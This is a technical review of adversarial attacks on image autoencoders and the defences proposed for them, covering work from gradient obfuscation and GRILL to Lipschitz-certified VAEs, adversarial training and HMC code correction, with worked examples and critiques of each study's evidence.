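Suppose the first layer of an encoder computes the sum and the difference of two pixels. The second layer copies the difference but multiplies changes in the sum by 0.01, or by 5 once the sum has risen by more than 0.1. A maximum-damage attack may change each pixel by up to 0.1 and starts from the random perturbation $(0.02, 0.01)$.

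If the attacker maximises the squared distance between codes, the gradient at the start is about $(0.02, -0.02)$. The attack brightens the first pixel, darkens the second and ends at $(0.1, -0.1)$, which moves the code by 0.2. If the attacker instead maximises the squared distance after the first layer, the gradient is $(0.08, 0.04)$. The attack then ends at $(0.1, 0.1)$ and moves the code by 0.5. The sum contributed too little to the first gradient to affect that attack's direction, even though changing the sum could move the code the most.

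The second attack had a lucky starting point, however. From $(-0.02, -0.01)$, it would have lowered the sum and moved the code by only 0.002. A loss on an earlier layer can provide a stronger gradient signal, but it doesn't always do more damage.

### Failed attacks on classifiers

Researchers working on classifiers had already overestimated defences by testing them with weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

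Gradients can become useless in several ways. A defence may include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or it may be random, so that the gradient from a single draw is unreliable. Its computation may also be so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, and dismissed an attack through the whole defence because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

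Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They ran PixelDefend normally to see what the classifier would receive. When computing the gradient, they treated PixelDefend as if it returned the image unchanged, so its derivative was 1 for each pixel. This approximation is rough, but over many steps it was good enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 9%.

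On MNIST, the same method succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, a similar defence. But Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave those images unchanged, so the classifier would still get them wrong. The attack's failures therefore came at least partly from Defense-GAN's imprecise search for a replacement image.

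They list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for reasons like these:

- A single step works better than many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- Even an unlimited budget doesn't bring complete success.

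The last sign is easy to adapt to autoencoders. With no limit on distortion, an attacker can replace the original image with the target, so a targeted attack that still does not fully succeed has an optimisation problem. The 16-step DRAW model's score of 95% against latent attacks looks like an example. The fourth sign is harder to interpret, because an attack with good gradients can still level off if it maximises the wrong quantity. This may have happened in Demchenko and colleagues' latent attack on fake-image detectors.

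Weak gradients can also be a deliberate part of a defence. In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2020) base a defence on the premise that attacks need input gradients that carry information about the meaningful structure of the data. This might stop an attacker who follows the defended network's own gradient, but not necessarily one who computes the gradient on a substitute network or approximates it, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend.

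#### Size or direction?

*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studies classifiers whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Such networks save memory and computation, and seemed to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale left a binary version of the VGG-16 classifier with 47% accuracy, and 20 random restarts reduced this only to 38%. A single run reduced the ordinary version's accuracy to 0.04%. But perturbations computed on an ordinary network fooled the binary network more often than those computed on the binary network itself, which is the second of the five signs.

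The remedy was to multiply the classifier's raw scores by a constant before computing the loss. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so the predictions stay the same. With a suitable constant for each attack, PGD reduced the binary VGG-16 to 0% accuracy.

Gupta and Ajanthan split the gradient into the network's Jacobian and an error signal, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The error signal almost disappears when the classifier is very confident. Since the PGD attack used only the signs of the gradient, they infer that rescaling made some zero entries nonzero.

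Rescaling the scores changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. Suppose the right class has a raw score of 30 and two wrong classes have 10 and 8. The error signal for the right class is then about two billionths. Dividing all the scores by 10 raises it to about 0.2, but also changes the relative weight of the two wrong classes in the gradient from about 7:1 to about 1.2:1. The attack may have improved because of the larger gradient, the new direction, or both.

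An attacker can't apply this remedy to an autoencoder, which has no class scores. The error signal is also less of a problem. If the loss is the squared distance between the clean and attacked reconstructions, the error signal grows as the attack makes progress. A poorly conditioned Jacobian could still be a problem, and Gupta and Ajanthan point out that rescaling has no effect in directions where the singular values are zero.

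### GRILL

In *GRILL*, also titled *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem by changing the loss. They first presented the attack as ALMA in May 2025 and had revised the paper by June 2026. GRILL stands for gradient signal restoration in ill-conditioned layers.

Their starting point is a loss that multiplies the damage to the code by the damage to the reconstruction. Let $D_{\text{lat}}$ be the distance between the clean and attacked codes and $D_{\text{out}}$ the distance between the two reconstructions. The attacker maximises $D_{\text{lat}} \cdot D_{\text{out}}$, and the product rule gives the gradient

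$$D_{\text{lat}}\,\nabla D_{\text{out}} + D_{\text{out}}\,\nabla D_{\text{lat}}$$

Backpropagation has to go through the decoder and the encoder to compute $\nabla D_{\text{out}}$, but only through the encoder to compute $\nabla D_{\text{lat}}$. If most of the gradient signal is lost in the decoder, $\nabla D_{\text{lat}}$ can still guide the attack.

Suppose the latent code has moved by 2 and the reconstruction by 0.5. For one pixel, the gradient of the output distance is −0.001 and that of the latent distance is 0.01. An attack on the output distance alone would darken the pixel. The product of the two distances has a gradient of $2 \times (-0.001) + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.003$, so an attack on the product would brighten it.

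Ramanaik and colleagues argue that the gradient stays significant unless both terms vanish. But the second term contains $D_{\text{out}}$ as a factor, so it is also small when the reconstruction has hardly changed. Like other maximum-damage attacks, this attack can't start at the clean image.

The product has a clearer effect on direction. Dividing its gradient by $D_{\text{lat}} \cdot D_{\text{out}}$ gives

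$$\frac{\nabla D_{\text{out}}}{D_{\text{out}}} + \frac{\nabla D_{\text{lat}}}{D_{\text{lat}}}$$

which is the gradient of $\log D_{\text{out}} + \log D_{\text{lat}}$. A signed attack ignores positive factors, so it takes exactly the same steps whether it maximises the product or the sum of the logarithms. (With Adam, the steps agree only roughly because its running averages combine gradients from several steps.) The attack therefore compares percentage changes in the two distances. This is convenient because the units of a code are arbitrary, and doubling every number in the code leaves the steps unchanged.

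#### Adding the layers in between

The encoder and the decoder each have many layers, and any of these can block the signal. GRILL therefore treats every boundary between two layers as a possible split into an encoder and a decoder. An autoencoder with $n$ layers has $n-1$ such splits. If $D_k$ is the distance between the clean and attacked activations after layer $k$, the attacker maximises

$$D_{\text{out}} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_k$$

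The gradient of $D_k$ passes through only the first $k$ layers, so if layer 10 blocks the signal, the terms for layers 1 to 9 are unaffected.

A layer with larger activations can dominate the sum of distances. If the distances are squared and one layer's activations are 100 times as large as another's, its term can be 10,000 times as large. The attacker can prevent this by weighting the terms or using a distance that ignores scale.

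GRILL also does not always recover a hidden direction. The two-pixel encoder, with its code treated as the output, has only one split, so GRILL multiplies the distance between codes by the distance after the first layer. At the starting point $(0.02, 0.01)$, the gradient of this product is about $(2.8, -1.6) \times 10^{-5}$. Its signs match those of the ordinary attack's gradient, so GRILL also misses the sum. The first-layer distance did weaken the gradient's pull on the second pixel, and with other weights it could have reversed that pull.

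#### One perturbation for many images

Most of the tests use universal perturbations, which are harder to find than a perturbation for a single image. The most damaging direction usually differs from image to image, so the attack has to find one that many images share. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation $\delta$ and choose a budget.
2. Add $\delta$ to every image in a batch and run the clean and altered images through the network.
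3. Compute the distance at every layer and at the output, form the GRILL loss, and find its gradient with respect to $\delta$.
4. Update $\delta$ with Adam.
5. Rescale $\delta$ so that its largest change to any pixel equals the budget, and continue with another batch.

Ramanaik and colleagues always use the full budget because this usually helps universal attacks. If the budget is 0.05 and one pixel has changed by 0.06, the clipping in PGD would reduce only that pixel's change, whereas rescaling multiplies every pixel's change by five sixths.

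### Results on undefended autoencoders

Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders. They trained a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE (TC-VAE for short) on CelebA faces. For NVAE and DiffAE they used published weights. DiffAE has a diffusion model as its decoder, which builds an image by removing noise over many steps. The fifth was a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. (They also attacked a defended model and vision-language models.)

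The experiments compared GRILL with latent and output attacks, using several distance measures for each, and evaluated every configuration on 2,000 images. The L-infinity budgets were 0.03 to 0.07 for the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, 0.03 to 0.05 for NVAE, and 0.27 to 0.33 for DiffAE. The measure of damage was the L2 distortion of the reconstructions.

GRILL did 38% to 57% more damage than the strongest rival attack on NVAE, 14% to 16% more on DiffAE, and up to 13% more on the TC-VAE. The difference was almost zero on the β-VAE and the masked autoencoder.

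The large gain on NVAE fits the theory. NVAE's training limits the largest singular values of its layers, which should make the model more stable, but lets the smallest ones approach zero. Ramanaik and colleagues found extremely small values in several layers. The results on the other models fit the theory less well. DiffAE has well-conditioned layers except for the last one in its encoder, so they expected GRILL to do about as well as the existing attacks, yet it gained more on DiffAE than on the TC-VAE. They expected modest gains on the β-VAE but found almost none. They acknowledge that the improvement on the TC-VAE suggests GRILL has benefits other than repairing weak gradients.

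These expectations were based on the singular values of each layer's weight matrix separately. The matrices $A$ and $B$ show that two badly conditioned layers can form a perfectly conditioned pair. The Jacobian also depends on the activation functions, and therefore on the image. Measuring the singular values of the combined Jacobian on real images would have tested the theory better.

The comparison on NVAE and DiffAE was also narrower than the one on the smaller models. Decoding takes a lot of computation in both, so Ramanaik and colleagues ran GRILL on the encoder alone and compared it only with latent attacks. An output attack might have done better than the strongest latent attack, as one did in Demchenko and colleagues' tests on the autoencoders of image generators. The biggest gains therefore show that including the encoder's hidden layers helps a latent attack, but not that GRILL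 beats every existing attack on these models. The comparison also didn't test whether GRILL gets around a decoder that blocks the gradient.

Each setting's result also comes from only one learned universal perturbation, so the 2,000 images show how much the damage varies between images, but not how much it would vary if the attack were run again from another starting point. A gain of more than 38% is unlikely to be luck, but luck could explain part of a 13% gain.

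The budgets for DiffAE are large. Even if its pixel values range from −1 to 1, as is common for diffusion models, a budget of 0.27 to 0.33 is 14% to 17% of the full range. Ramanaik and colleagues say DiffAE needs large budgets because its images have a higher resolution. This explanation is surprising, because more pixels normally let an attacker combine more small changes.

All five models have continuous codes. Ramanaik and colleagues leave out autoencoders that replace each code vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A small change to the input usually doesn't change which entry is nearest, so the derivative of the replacement step is zero almost everywhere. Distances at layers before this step would still have useful gradients. An attacker could also compute the gradient as if the replacement changed nothing, as Athalye and colleagues did against PixelDefend.

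### Where GRILL's advantage comes from

Ramanaik and colleagues used Adam for the attacks, and Adam's steps hardly depend on the overall size of the gradient. The method may therefore not work the way its name implies, by restoring a gradient that had become too small.

The exception is a gradient so small that Adam's stability constant shortens the steps or the computer rounds entries to zero, which could happen in a network as deep as NVAE. Multiplying the ordinary latent attack's loss by a million, or running the attack at higher numerical precision, would be an easy test. If the attack then matched GRILL, the size of the gradient would explain the original difference between them.

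Ramanaik and colleagues include histograms of the attack gradients, but these can't settle this question, because rescaling the loss would change the histograms without improving the direction.

GRILL could also work because the hidden layers point the attack in better directions, as the first layer did from one of the two starting points in the two-pixel example. In that case, the latent attack gets stuck, and GRILL finds perturbations that move the code further. Or GRILL's objective could match damage to the image more closely than the distance between codes does.

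These two explanations can be told apart without new attacks by measuring how far GRILL's perturbation moves the code, using the same distance that the latent attack maximises. If it moves the code further than the latent attack's perturbation does, the latent attack failed to maximise its own loss. If it moves the code less but damages the reconstruction more, the latent attack did maximise its loss, but the distance between codes was the wrong thing to maximise.

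For NVAE, the second outcome seems more likely. Kuzina and colleagues' attack on eight of its code layers moved the code further than their attack on two, but damaged the image less. A latent attack on all of NVAE's code layers could have the same problem, even with perfect gradients. However, their attacks were targeted at individual faces, while GRILL's results are for untargeted universal attacks.

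Ramanaik and colleagues also ran an ablation that removed the output distance from the loss. This isolates that factor's role, but the sum over the layers still changes both the gradient and the objective. A more direct test of the theory would add distances at only a few layers. If badly conditioned layers are the problem, a distance measured just before such a layer should help much more than one measured just after it.

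No independent group seems to have published a replication. One would take fairly little work, because Ramanaik and colleagues have released their code and the weights of NVAE and DiffAE are public.

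## Defences for autoencoders and attacks adapted to them

Researchers have tried to make autoencoders more robust by adding penalties to the training objective, limiting how sharply the network can respond to changes in its input, training on attacked images, and correcting the latent code before decoding it. Most of these defences reduce reconstruction quality, increase computing time, or both. Their benefits are harder to establish, because any defence looks effective when tested against a weak attack.

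An adaptive attack is one that the attacker optimises with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence is part of training, the gradient of the trained network already reflects it, so the attacker needs little extra work to adapt. If the defence is an extra step between the encoder and the decoder, the attacker must also account for that step.

### Penalising dependence between the numbers in a code

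The β-TCVAE penalises total correlation, which measures how strongly the numbers in a code depend on each other across the whole training set. Let $q(z)$ be the average of the encoder's distributions over all training images, and $q(z_j)$ the distribution of coordinate $j$ on its own. Then

$$\mathrm{TC} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Suppose a code has two numbers, and half the images have codes close to $(1, 1)$ and the other half close to $(-1, -1)$. Either number can then be predicted from the other, and the total correlation is about $\log 2 = 0.69$. The total correlation would be zero if the codes were spread evenly over all four combinations of 1 and −1.

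Willetts and colleagues proposed this penalty as a defence because it also makes the encoder noisier, which would make the autoencoder behave less like a lookup table. They don't claim that independent latent variables are harder to attack. On CelebA, encoder noise levelled off in a β-VAE but not in a β-TCVAE.

The extra noise makes reconstructions worse. Kuzina and colleagues later trained β-TCVAEs on MNIST and measured a squared error of 828 with a penalty weight of 2 and 1,686 with a weight of 10, compared with 579 for an ordinary VAE.

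#### Seatbelt-VAE

To win back reconstruction quality, Willetts and colleagues turned to hierarchical VAEs. The penalty had not helped models whose decoder receives only the bottom code, so they designed the Seatbelt-VAE, in which the decoder receives the codes from all $L$ layers. Training maximises

$$\text{ELBO} - (\beta - 1)\,\mathrm{TC}(z_L)$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(z_L)$ is the total correlation of the top code. With a single layer, the model is a β-TCVAE.

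They tested the models on rendered chairs and faces with an output attack and two latent attacks, one using the KL divergence and the other the Wasserstein distance. For two Gaussians with independent coordinates, the squared Wasserstein distance is $\|\mu' - \mu_t\|_2^2 + \|\sigma' - \sigma_t\|_2^2$, so small standard deviations don't inflate it as they do the KL divergence. The latent attacks on Seatbelt-VAEs targeted all layers at once, which worked better than targeting only the top or bottom layer. As the penalty weight rose to its largest value, the attacker's final KL loss on a four-layer Seatbelt-VAE grew by a factor of about ten million. Over the same range, the negative log-probability of the target image, which measures how far the attacked reconstruction is from the target, only doubled.

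The factor of ten million is hard to accept as a measure of robustness. The attack minimises the divergence between codes plus $\lambda$ times the size of the perturbation, and Willetts and colleagues tried 50 values of $\lambda$ between about a millionth and a million. With the largest values, the attacker's best option is to leave the image almost unchanged, so the loss is close to the divergence between the codes of two ordinary images. That divergence can grow simply because the model uses less noise or spreads its codes further apart. With the smallest values, distortion adds almost nothing to the loss, so a loss that stays high suggests that the optimisation failed.

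In the examples that Willetts and colleagues show, the optimiser hardly moved away from the original when it attacked a Seatbelt-VAE, and they read this as robustness. However, the 16-step DRAW model also looked almost invulnerable to latent attacks, but output attacks cut its score sharply. Willetts and colleagues' output attack is better evidence because it doesn't have to match the codes of several layers. The Seatbelt-VAE also resisted that attack better than the β-TCVAE did.

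They also trained classifiers on the codes and altered each image to move its code towards that of an image with a different label. On SVHN, this reduced accuracy from 72% to 15% for the ordinary VAE, from 69% to 46% for the β-TCVAE and from 78% to 57% for the Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR-10, the Seatbelt-VAE lost 9 percentage points and the VAE lost 41, but the Seatbelt-VAE was less accurate before the attack, at 48% compared with 57%.

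It is doubtful whether the penalty helps on its own. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, Kuzina and colleagues found that the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions on MNIST was 0.70 for both a β-TCVAE and an ordinary VAE. On Fashion-MNIST the β-TCVAE did worse, scoring 0.52 against the VAE's 0.59. Their β-TCVAEs had only one layer of codes, so these results don't contradict those for the Seatbelt-VAE.

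### Limiting how fast the output can change

A penalty may encourage a smooth network but doesn't guarantee one, so in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues fix the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder before training. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between any two inputs. It limits magnification everywhere, whereas the Jacobian describes it only near one image.

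To enforce the limit, they adjust each weight matrix until it is approximately orthonormal, so that it cannot stretch its input in any direction. They also use the GroupSort activation function, which reorders values without increasing the distance between inputs. They then scale the output of each of the $L$ layers by $M^{1/L}$, which gives the whole network a Lipschitz constant of at most $M$. For three layers and $M = 5$, the factor is about 1.7 per layer.

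#### From Lipschitz constants to a certified radius

Let $M_{\text{dec}}$ be the Lipschitz constant of the decoder and $M_{\text{enc}}$ that of the encoder's mean, and suppose the VAE uses the same standard deviations $\sigma$ for every image. If $z$ and $z'$ are codes drawn for the clean and attacked images, their reconstructions can differ by at most $M_{\text{dec}}\|z' - z\|_2$. The attack can move the mean of the code by at most $M_{\text{enc}}\|\delta\|_2$, and the sampling noise adds to this, so

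$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z' - z\|_2^2 \le M_{\text{enc}}^2\|\delta\|_2^2 + 4\|\sigma\|_2^2$$

(For two independent draws, $2\|\sigma\|_2^2$ would be enough.) Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its mean divided by the threshold. The probability that the two reconstructions differ by more than $r$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{M_{\text{dec}}^2\left(M_{\text{enc}}^2\|\delta\|_2^2 + 4\|\sigma\|_2^2\right)}{r^2}$$

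If the user wants the reconstructions to stay within $r$ with a probability of at least $\gamma$, this expression must not exceed $1 - \gamma$. Solving for the size of the perturbation gives the certified radius:

$$R = \frac{1}{M_{\text{enc}}}\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\frac{r^2}{M_{\text{dec}}^2} - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

The guarantee holds against any attack method as long as the perturbation's L2 norm is below $R$. This radius is exact and applies to every image, whereas the margin theorem of Camuto and colleagues is only approximate for non-negligible perturbations.

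Barrett and colleagues mostly use $r = 8$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and codes of 10 numbers. With a noise norm of 0.1 and both Lipschitz constants at 5, the radius is 0.22, or two grey levels per pixel when spread over an MNIST digit. With both constants at 10, it falls to 0.053, about half a grey level per pixel.

The guarantee is also fairly permissive. An L2 change of 8 is as large as turning 64 of the 784 pixels from black to white, enough to redraw a good part of a digit, and a probability of 0.5 means the reconstruction may exceed even this limit half the time. The paper's second bound is more useful for stricter probabilities. With both constants at 5, it gives a radius of about 0.13 for a probability of 0.99, but with both at 10 it gives no guarantee.

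#### Measured robustness and cost

The margins that Barrett and colleagues estimated with maximum-damage attacks were always larger than the certified ones, as expected. On MNIST, the constrained VAEs had larger margins on average than a standard VAE. Only Lipschitz constants of about 5 to 10 were useful. Smaller constants damaged the reconstructions too much, and larger ones left the models about as robust as a standard VAE.

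The constraint also spreads the codes over a much wider region than the prior covers, plausibly because a decoder that can't change quickly needs more distance between codes to produce different images. Random samples from the prior then land where there are few training codes, which makes newly generated images worse. Barrett and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the KL term more weight.

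### Training on attacked images

A Lipschitz constraint limits the network's response to input perturbations in every direction, including directions no attacker would choose. Adversarial training instead looks for damaging perturbations and trains the network to resist them.

*Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) trains VAEs to resist attacks on their codes. During training, a PGD attack alters each image within an L-infinity budget to move its code as far as possible, and a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance pulls the clean and attacked codes together. The Autoencoding VAE, a related method from the same year, trains the encoder and decoder to be consistent, so that re-encoding a reconstruction gives a similar code.

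The protection can stop abruptly when an attack exceeds the budget used in training. Kuzina and colleagues quote results for a classifier that reads digits from the codes of coloured MNIST images. With a smooth encoder evidently trained at a budget of 0.1, the classifier's accuracy was 94% on clean images, 89% under an attack with the same budget, and 2% under an attack with a budget of 0.2. Training the encoder at a budget of 0.2 raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 87%.

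It is less clear how much accuracy the smooth encoders lose. Their quoted squared error is about 1,370, compared with 261 for the ordinary VAE that Kuzina and colleagues trained. Kuzina's team suspected a mistake in the original evaluation and contacted Cemgil's team, but they note that the two groups' models and test procedures may differ.

#### A deterministic alternative

In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary* (2022), Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues, a team led from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, apply adversarial training to an autoencoder without a random encoder. Training keeps the codes close to a mixture of Gaussians, which groups similar images together. For each batch, the method works as follows:

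1. Alter every image with a single signed gradient step that increases the distance between its clean and attacked codes.
2. Encode the altered images.
3. Push both sets of codes towards the same mixture of Gaussians.
4. Penalise differences between each clean code and its attacked partner.
5. Add noise to the clean codes and train the decoder to rebuild the original images from them.

The fourth step compares rankings. If a number in a clean code is higher than 30% of the clean values in that position, the corresponding number in the attacked code should be higher than 30% of the attacked values. If it is higher than 70% instead, the squared difference is 0.16. This comparison would miss an attack that moved all codes by the same amount, but such a shift would violate the third step. Another term in the loss pushes the correlation between clean and attacked codes toward a strength $\alpha$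 that the user chooses.

One signed step takes less computation than a PGD attack, and an iteration of smooth-encoder training took about twice as long. But Mądry and colleagues found that single-step training can produce classifiers that resist single-step attacks and still fail against PGD.

Saseendran and colleagues ran the same maximum-damage attack on all of these models, so their study is the most useful comparison of training-time defences here. They attacked 100 test images in 10 trials with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The table gives their results on MNIST, with similarity in MS-SSIM for each budget. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares newly generated images with real ones, and lower is better.

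| Model | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 43.2 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 45.6 |
| Lipschitz-constrained VAE | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 59.5 |
| Smooth encoder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 47.3 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 48.5 |
| Deterministic autoencoder with adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 39.4 |

The Lipschitz-constrained VAE did poorly here, but even the smallest budget is more than four times its certified radius in the example with constants of 5. On CelebA, the deterministic model did only slightly better than the smooth encoder, with a similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.76 at a budget of 5.

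The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. The FID measures the quality of new images drawn from the mixture, whereas defences usually make reconstructions worse. The comparison with VAEs also does not separate the effect of the defence from that of using another type of autoencoder. A better baseline is the same deterministic model without adversarial training, which scored 38.9 on MNIST. The defended version scored 39.4, so the generated images, at least, were hardly worse. Saseendran and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructions deteriorate if the coupling between clean and attacked codes is too strong.

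The undefended deterministic model had similarities of 0.75, 0.37 and 0.30, and resisted attacks about as well as the Lipschitz-constrained VAE. Adding attacked images to the training data without coupling each one to its original raised the similarities to 0.79, 0.56 and 0.54. The coupling accounts for the rest of the improvement.

Saseendran and colleagues also trained a classifier on the codes, then tested it with an attack that steered codes towards those of a target image. On MNIST, with a budget of 1, the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 92% on their model's codes and from 92% to 59% on the VAE's. An attack that maximised the classifier's own loss would be a harder test, and they warn that they can't guarantee the same robustness against new attacks.

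### Correcting the code before decoding

Kuzina and colleagues leave the trained VAE unchanged and correct its codes at inference time. Suppose an attack makes the encoder give an image of a seven the code of a zero. The decoder then draws a zero, and the attacked image, which still looks like a seven, is very improbable under that output. This mismatch can reveal the error. A better code would make the attacked image probable.

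The distribution over such codes is the posterior, $p(z|x') \propto p(x'|z)\,p(z)$. Kuzina and colleagues draw a code from it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that treats the code like a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is

$$U(z) = -\log p(x'|z) - \log p(z)$$

so the valleys contain the probable codes. The correction works as follows:

1. Encode the received image and draw a code $z$.
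2. Draw a random momentum $m$ from a standard normal distribution, with one number for each number in the code.
3. Change the momentum by $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(z)$, move the code by $\eta m$, and change the momentum by $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(z)$ at the new position. Repeat this a set number of times.
4. Calculate the energy $H = U(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|_2^2$ before and after the move. Accept the new code with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$, and otherwise return to the old one.
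5. Repeat from step 2 for the chosen number of HMC steps, then decode the final code.

(The paper prints the momentum term with a minus sign, which doesn't fit a momentum drawn from a standard normal distribution.)

In a simple example, the image is one pixel and the code is one number. The decoder copies the code to the pixel with a standard deviation of 0.5, so up to a constant $U(z) = 2(x' - z)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$. The received pixel is 1, but the attack makes the encoder return −1, where $U$ is 8.5. The minimum of $U$ is 0.4, at $z = 0.8$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an initial momentum of 0.3, the gradient raises the momentum to 0.75, the code moves to −0.925, and the momentum rises again to 1.18. The total energy falls slightly, from 8.545 to 8.537, so the method would accept this move. Each HMC step replaces the momentum gained during the descent with a new one, and the code eventually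 fluctuates around 0.8.

#### Why the correction should work

Kuzina and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far the corrected code for an attacked image can be from the normal code for the clean one. They measure this in total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $q_T$ for the distribution of codes after $T$ HMC steps,

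$$\mathrm{TV}\big(q_T(z|x'),\, q(z|x)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}\big(q_T(z|x'),\, p(z|x')\big) + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)} + o\big(\sqrt{\|\delta\|}\big)$$

More HMC steps reduce the first term on the right-hand side of the bound. The KL term is the encoder's ordinary error on clean images, which no correction can remove. The last term comes from the attack and approaches zero as the perturbation shrinks. The bound doesn't provide a numerical value for a perturbation of 0.1, so it explains the method but doesn't certify robustness within a given radius.

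They also checked 500 attacks on an MNIST VAE. After the correction, the attacked codes tended to be more probable given the original image. The shift was statistically significant ($p = 0.029$) but not large.

#### Results against an attacker who ignores the correction

In the main tests, the attack did not take the correction into account. The table compares an ordinary VAE with and without the correction. Similarity is the MS-SSIM between the clean and attacked reconstructions, and accuracy is how often a classifier trained on the codes identifies the digit or clothing item correctly. In the accuracy tests, the attack maximised the classifier's loss.

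| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, budget 0.1 | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.96 |
| Similarity, budget 0.2 | 0.36 → 0.76 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.90 |
| Accuracy without attack | 90% → 76% | 78% → 56% | 100% → 42% |
| Accuracy, budget 0.1 | 8% → 25% | 0% → 14% | 4% → 16% |

The correction helped reconstructions much more than classifiers. It even improved the reconstruction of clean images, reducing the squared error on MNIST from 579 to 478. But the classifiers lost a lot of accuracy on clean images and remained poor under attack. They were trained on the encoder's mean codes, and the corrected codes probably follow a different distribution. Training a classifier on corrected codes might recover part of the loss.

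Kuzina and colleagues' HMC correction also improved the reconstructions of NVAE, the deep hierarchical VAE, when the attack targeted its top layers of codes. The correction is slow for such a large model, where 1,000 steps raised the processing time for one CelebA image from 0.4 to 63 seconds. On MNIST, 500 steps took only 0.05 seconds per image, though this was about 500 times as long as without the correction. In a separate test, the first 100 steps gave most of the benefit, so running fewer steps may save much of that time.

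### Adaptive attacks on corrected codes

In their main tests, Kuzina and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no access to the HMC correction. They considered this reasonable because HMC requires the decoder, which an attacker may not have. In the scenario of Kos and colleagues, however, the attacker has a copy of the whole VAE. Kuzina and colleagues therefore also tested an attack that included HMC and maximised the squared distance between the corrected codes.

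This attack largely failed at small budgets, where the clean and attacked reconstructions were about as similar to each other as the clean and attacked inputs were. With very large budgets, the attacker changed the digit in the input, for instance by turning a four into a zero. The reconstruction changed too, but that isn't a failure of the defence, because the decoder should reconstruct whichever digit the input shows.

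The result is encouraging, but HMC is random and requires a very long computation, two of the features that Athalye and colleagues found made gradients useless in defences for classifiers. Running 500 HMC steps with 20 moves each requires about 10,000 gradients of the decoder, and the attacker has to differentiate through all of them. An attacker could average over several draws, or approximate the gradient of HMC as Athalye and colleagues did for PixelDefend.

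#### GRILL against the correction

Ramanaik and colleagues tested the defence with GRILL, whose loss adds up the damage at the hidden layers and multiplies the sum by the damage to the output. They added the HMC correction to all five of their autoencoders and computed universal perturbations with the defence active. For each model, they compared the best version of GRILL with the strongest existing attack, both chosen in tests without a defence. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the existing attack.

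| Model | GRILL's advantage without a defence | GRILL's advantage with HMC |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 38% to 57% | up to 102% |
| β-VAE | almost none | up to 78% |
| TC-VAE | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| DiffAE | 14% to 16% | up to 15% |
| Masked autoencoder | almost none | none |

Overall, distortion was lower with the defence than without it, so HMC still offered some protection. The percentages compare two attacks on the same defended model and are not failure rates of the defence, so GRILL can have a large advantage even when the defence is fairly effective. For example, suppose GRILL and its rival each cause a distortion of 50 on an undefended model, and the defence reduces these to 17.8 and 10. GRILL's advantage is then 78%, although the defence has removed 64% of the distortion GRILL caused.

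On the masked autoencoder, by contrast, GRILL had no advantage. Ramanaik and colleagues explain that HMC is less effective on this model because its codes are deterministic. HMC needs a prior to define which codes are probable, and a masked autoencoder isn't trained with one. Both attacks could therefore do similar damage, since the defence did little to stop either. Calculating a failure rate would require setting a limit on acceptable distortion, such as the $r$ in Camuto and colleagues' criterion, and counting how many attacked reconstructions exceed it.

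GRILL's advantage grew on the β-VAE and TC-VAE because HMC weakened the existing attacks more than it weakened GRILL. Ramanaik and colleagues attribute this to the hidden layers before the latent code, which still provide a useful gradient when the signal from the corrected code fades. Part of HMC's apparent strength would then come from weak gradients, so an attack on the final codes alone, such as the one Kuzina and colleagues used, can make the defence look stronger than it is.

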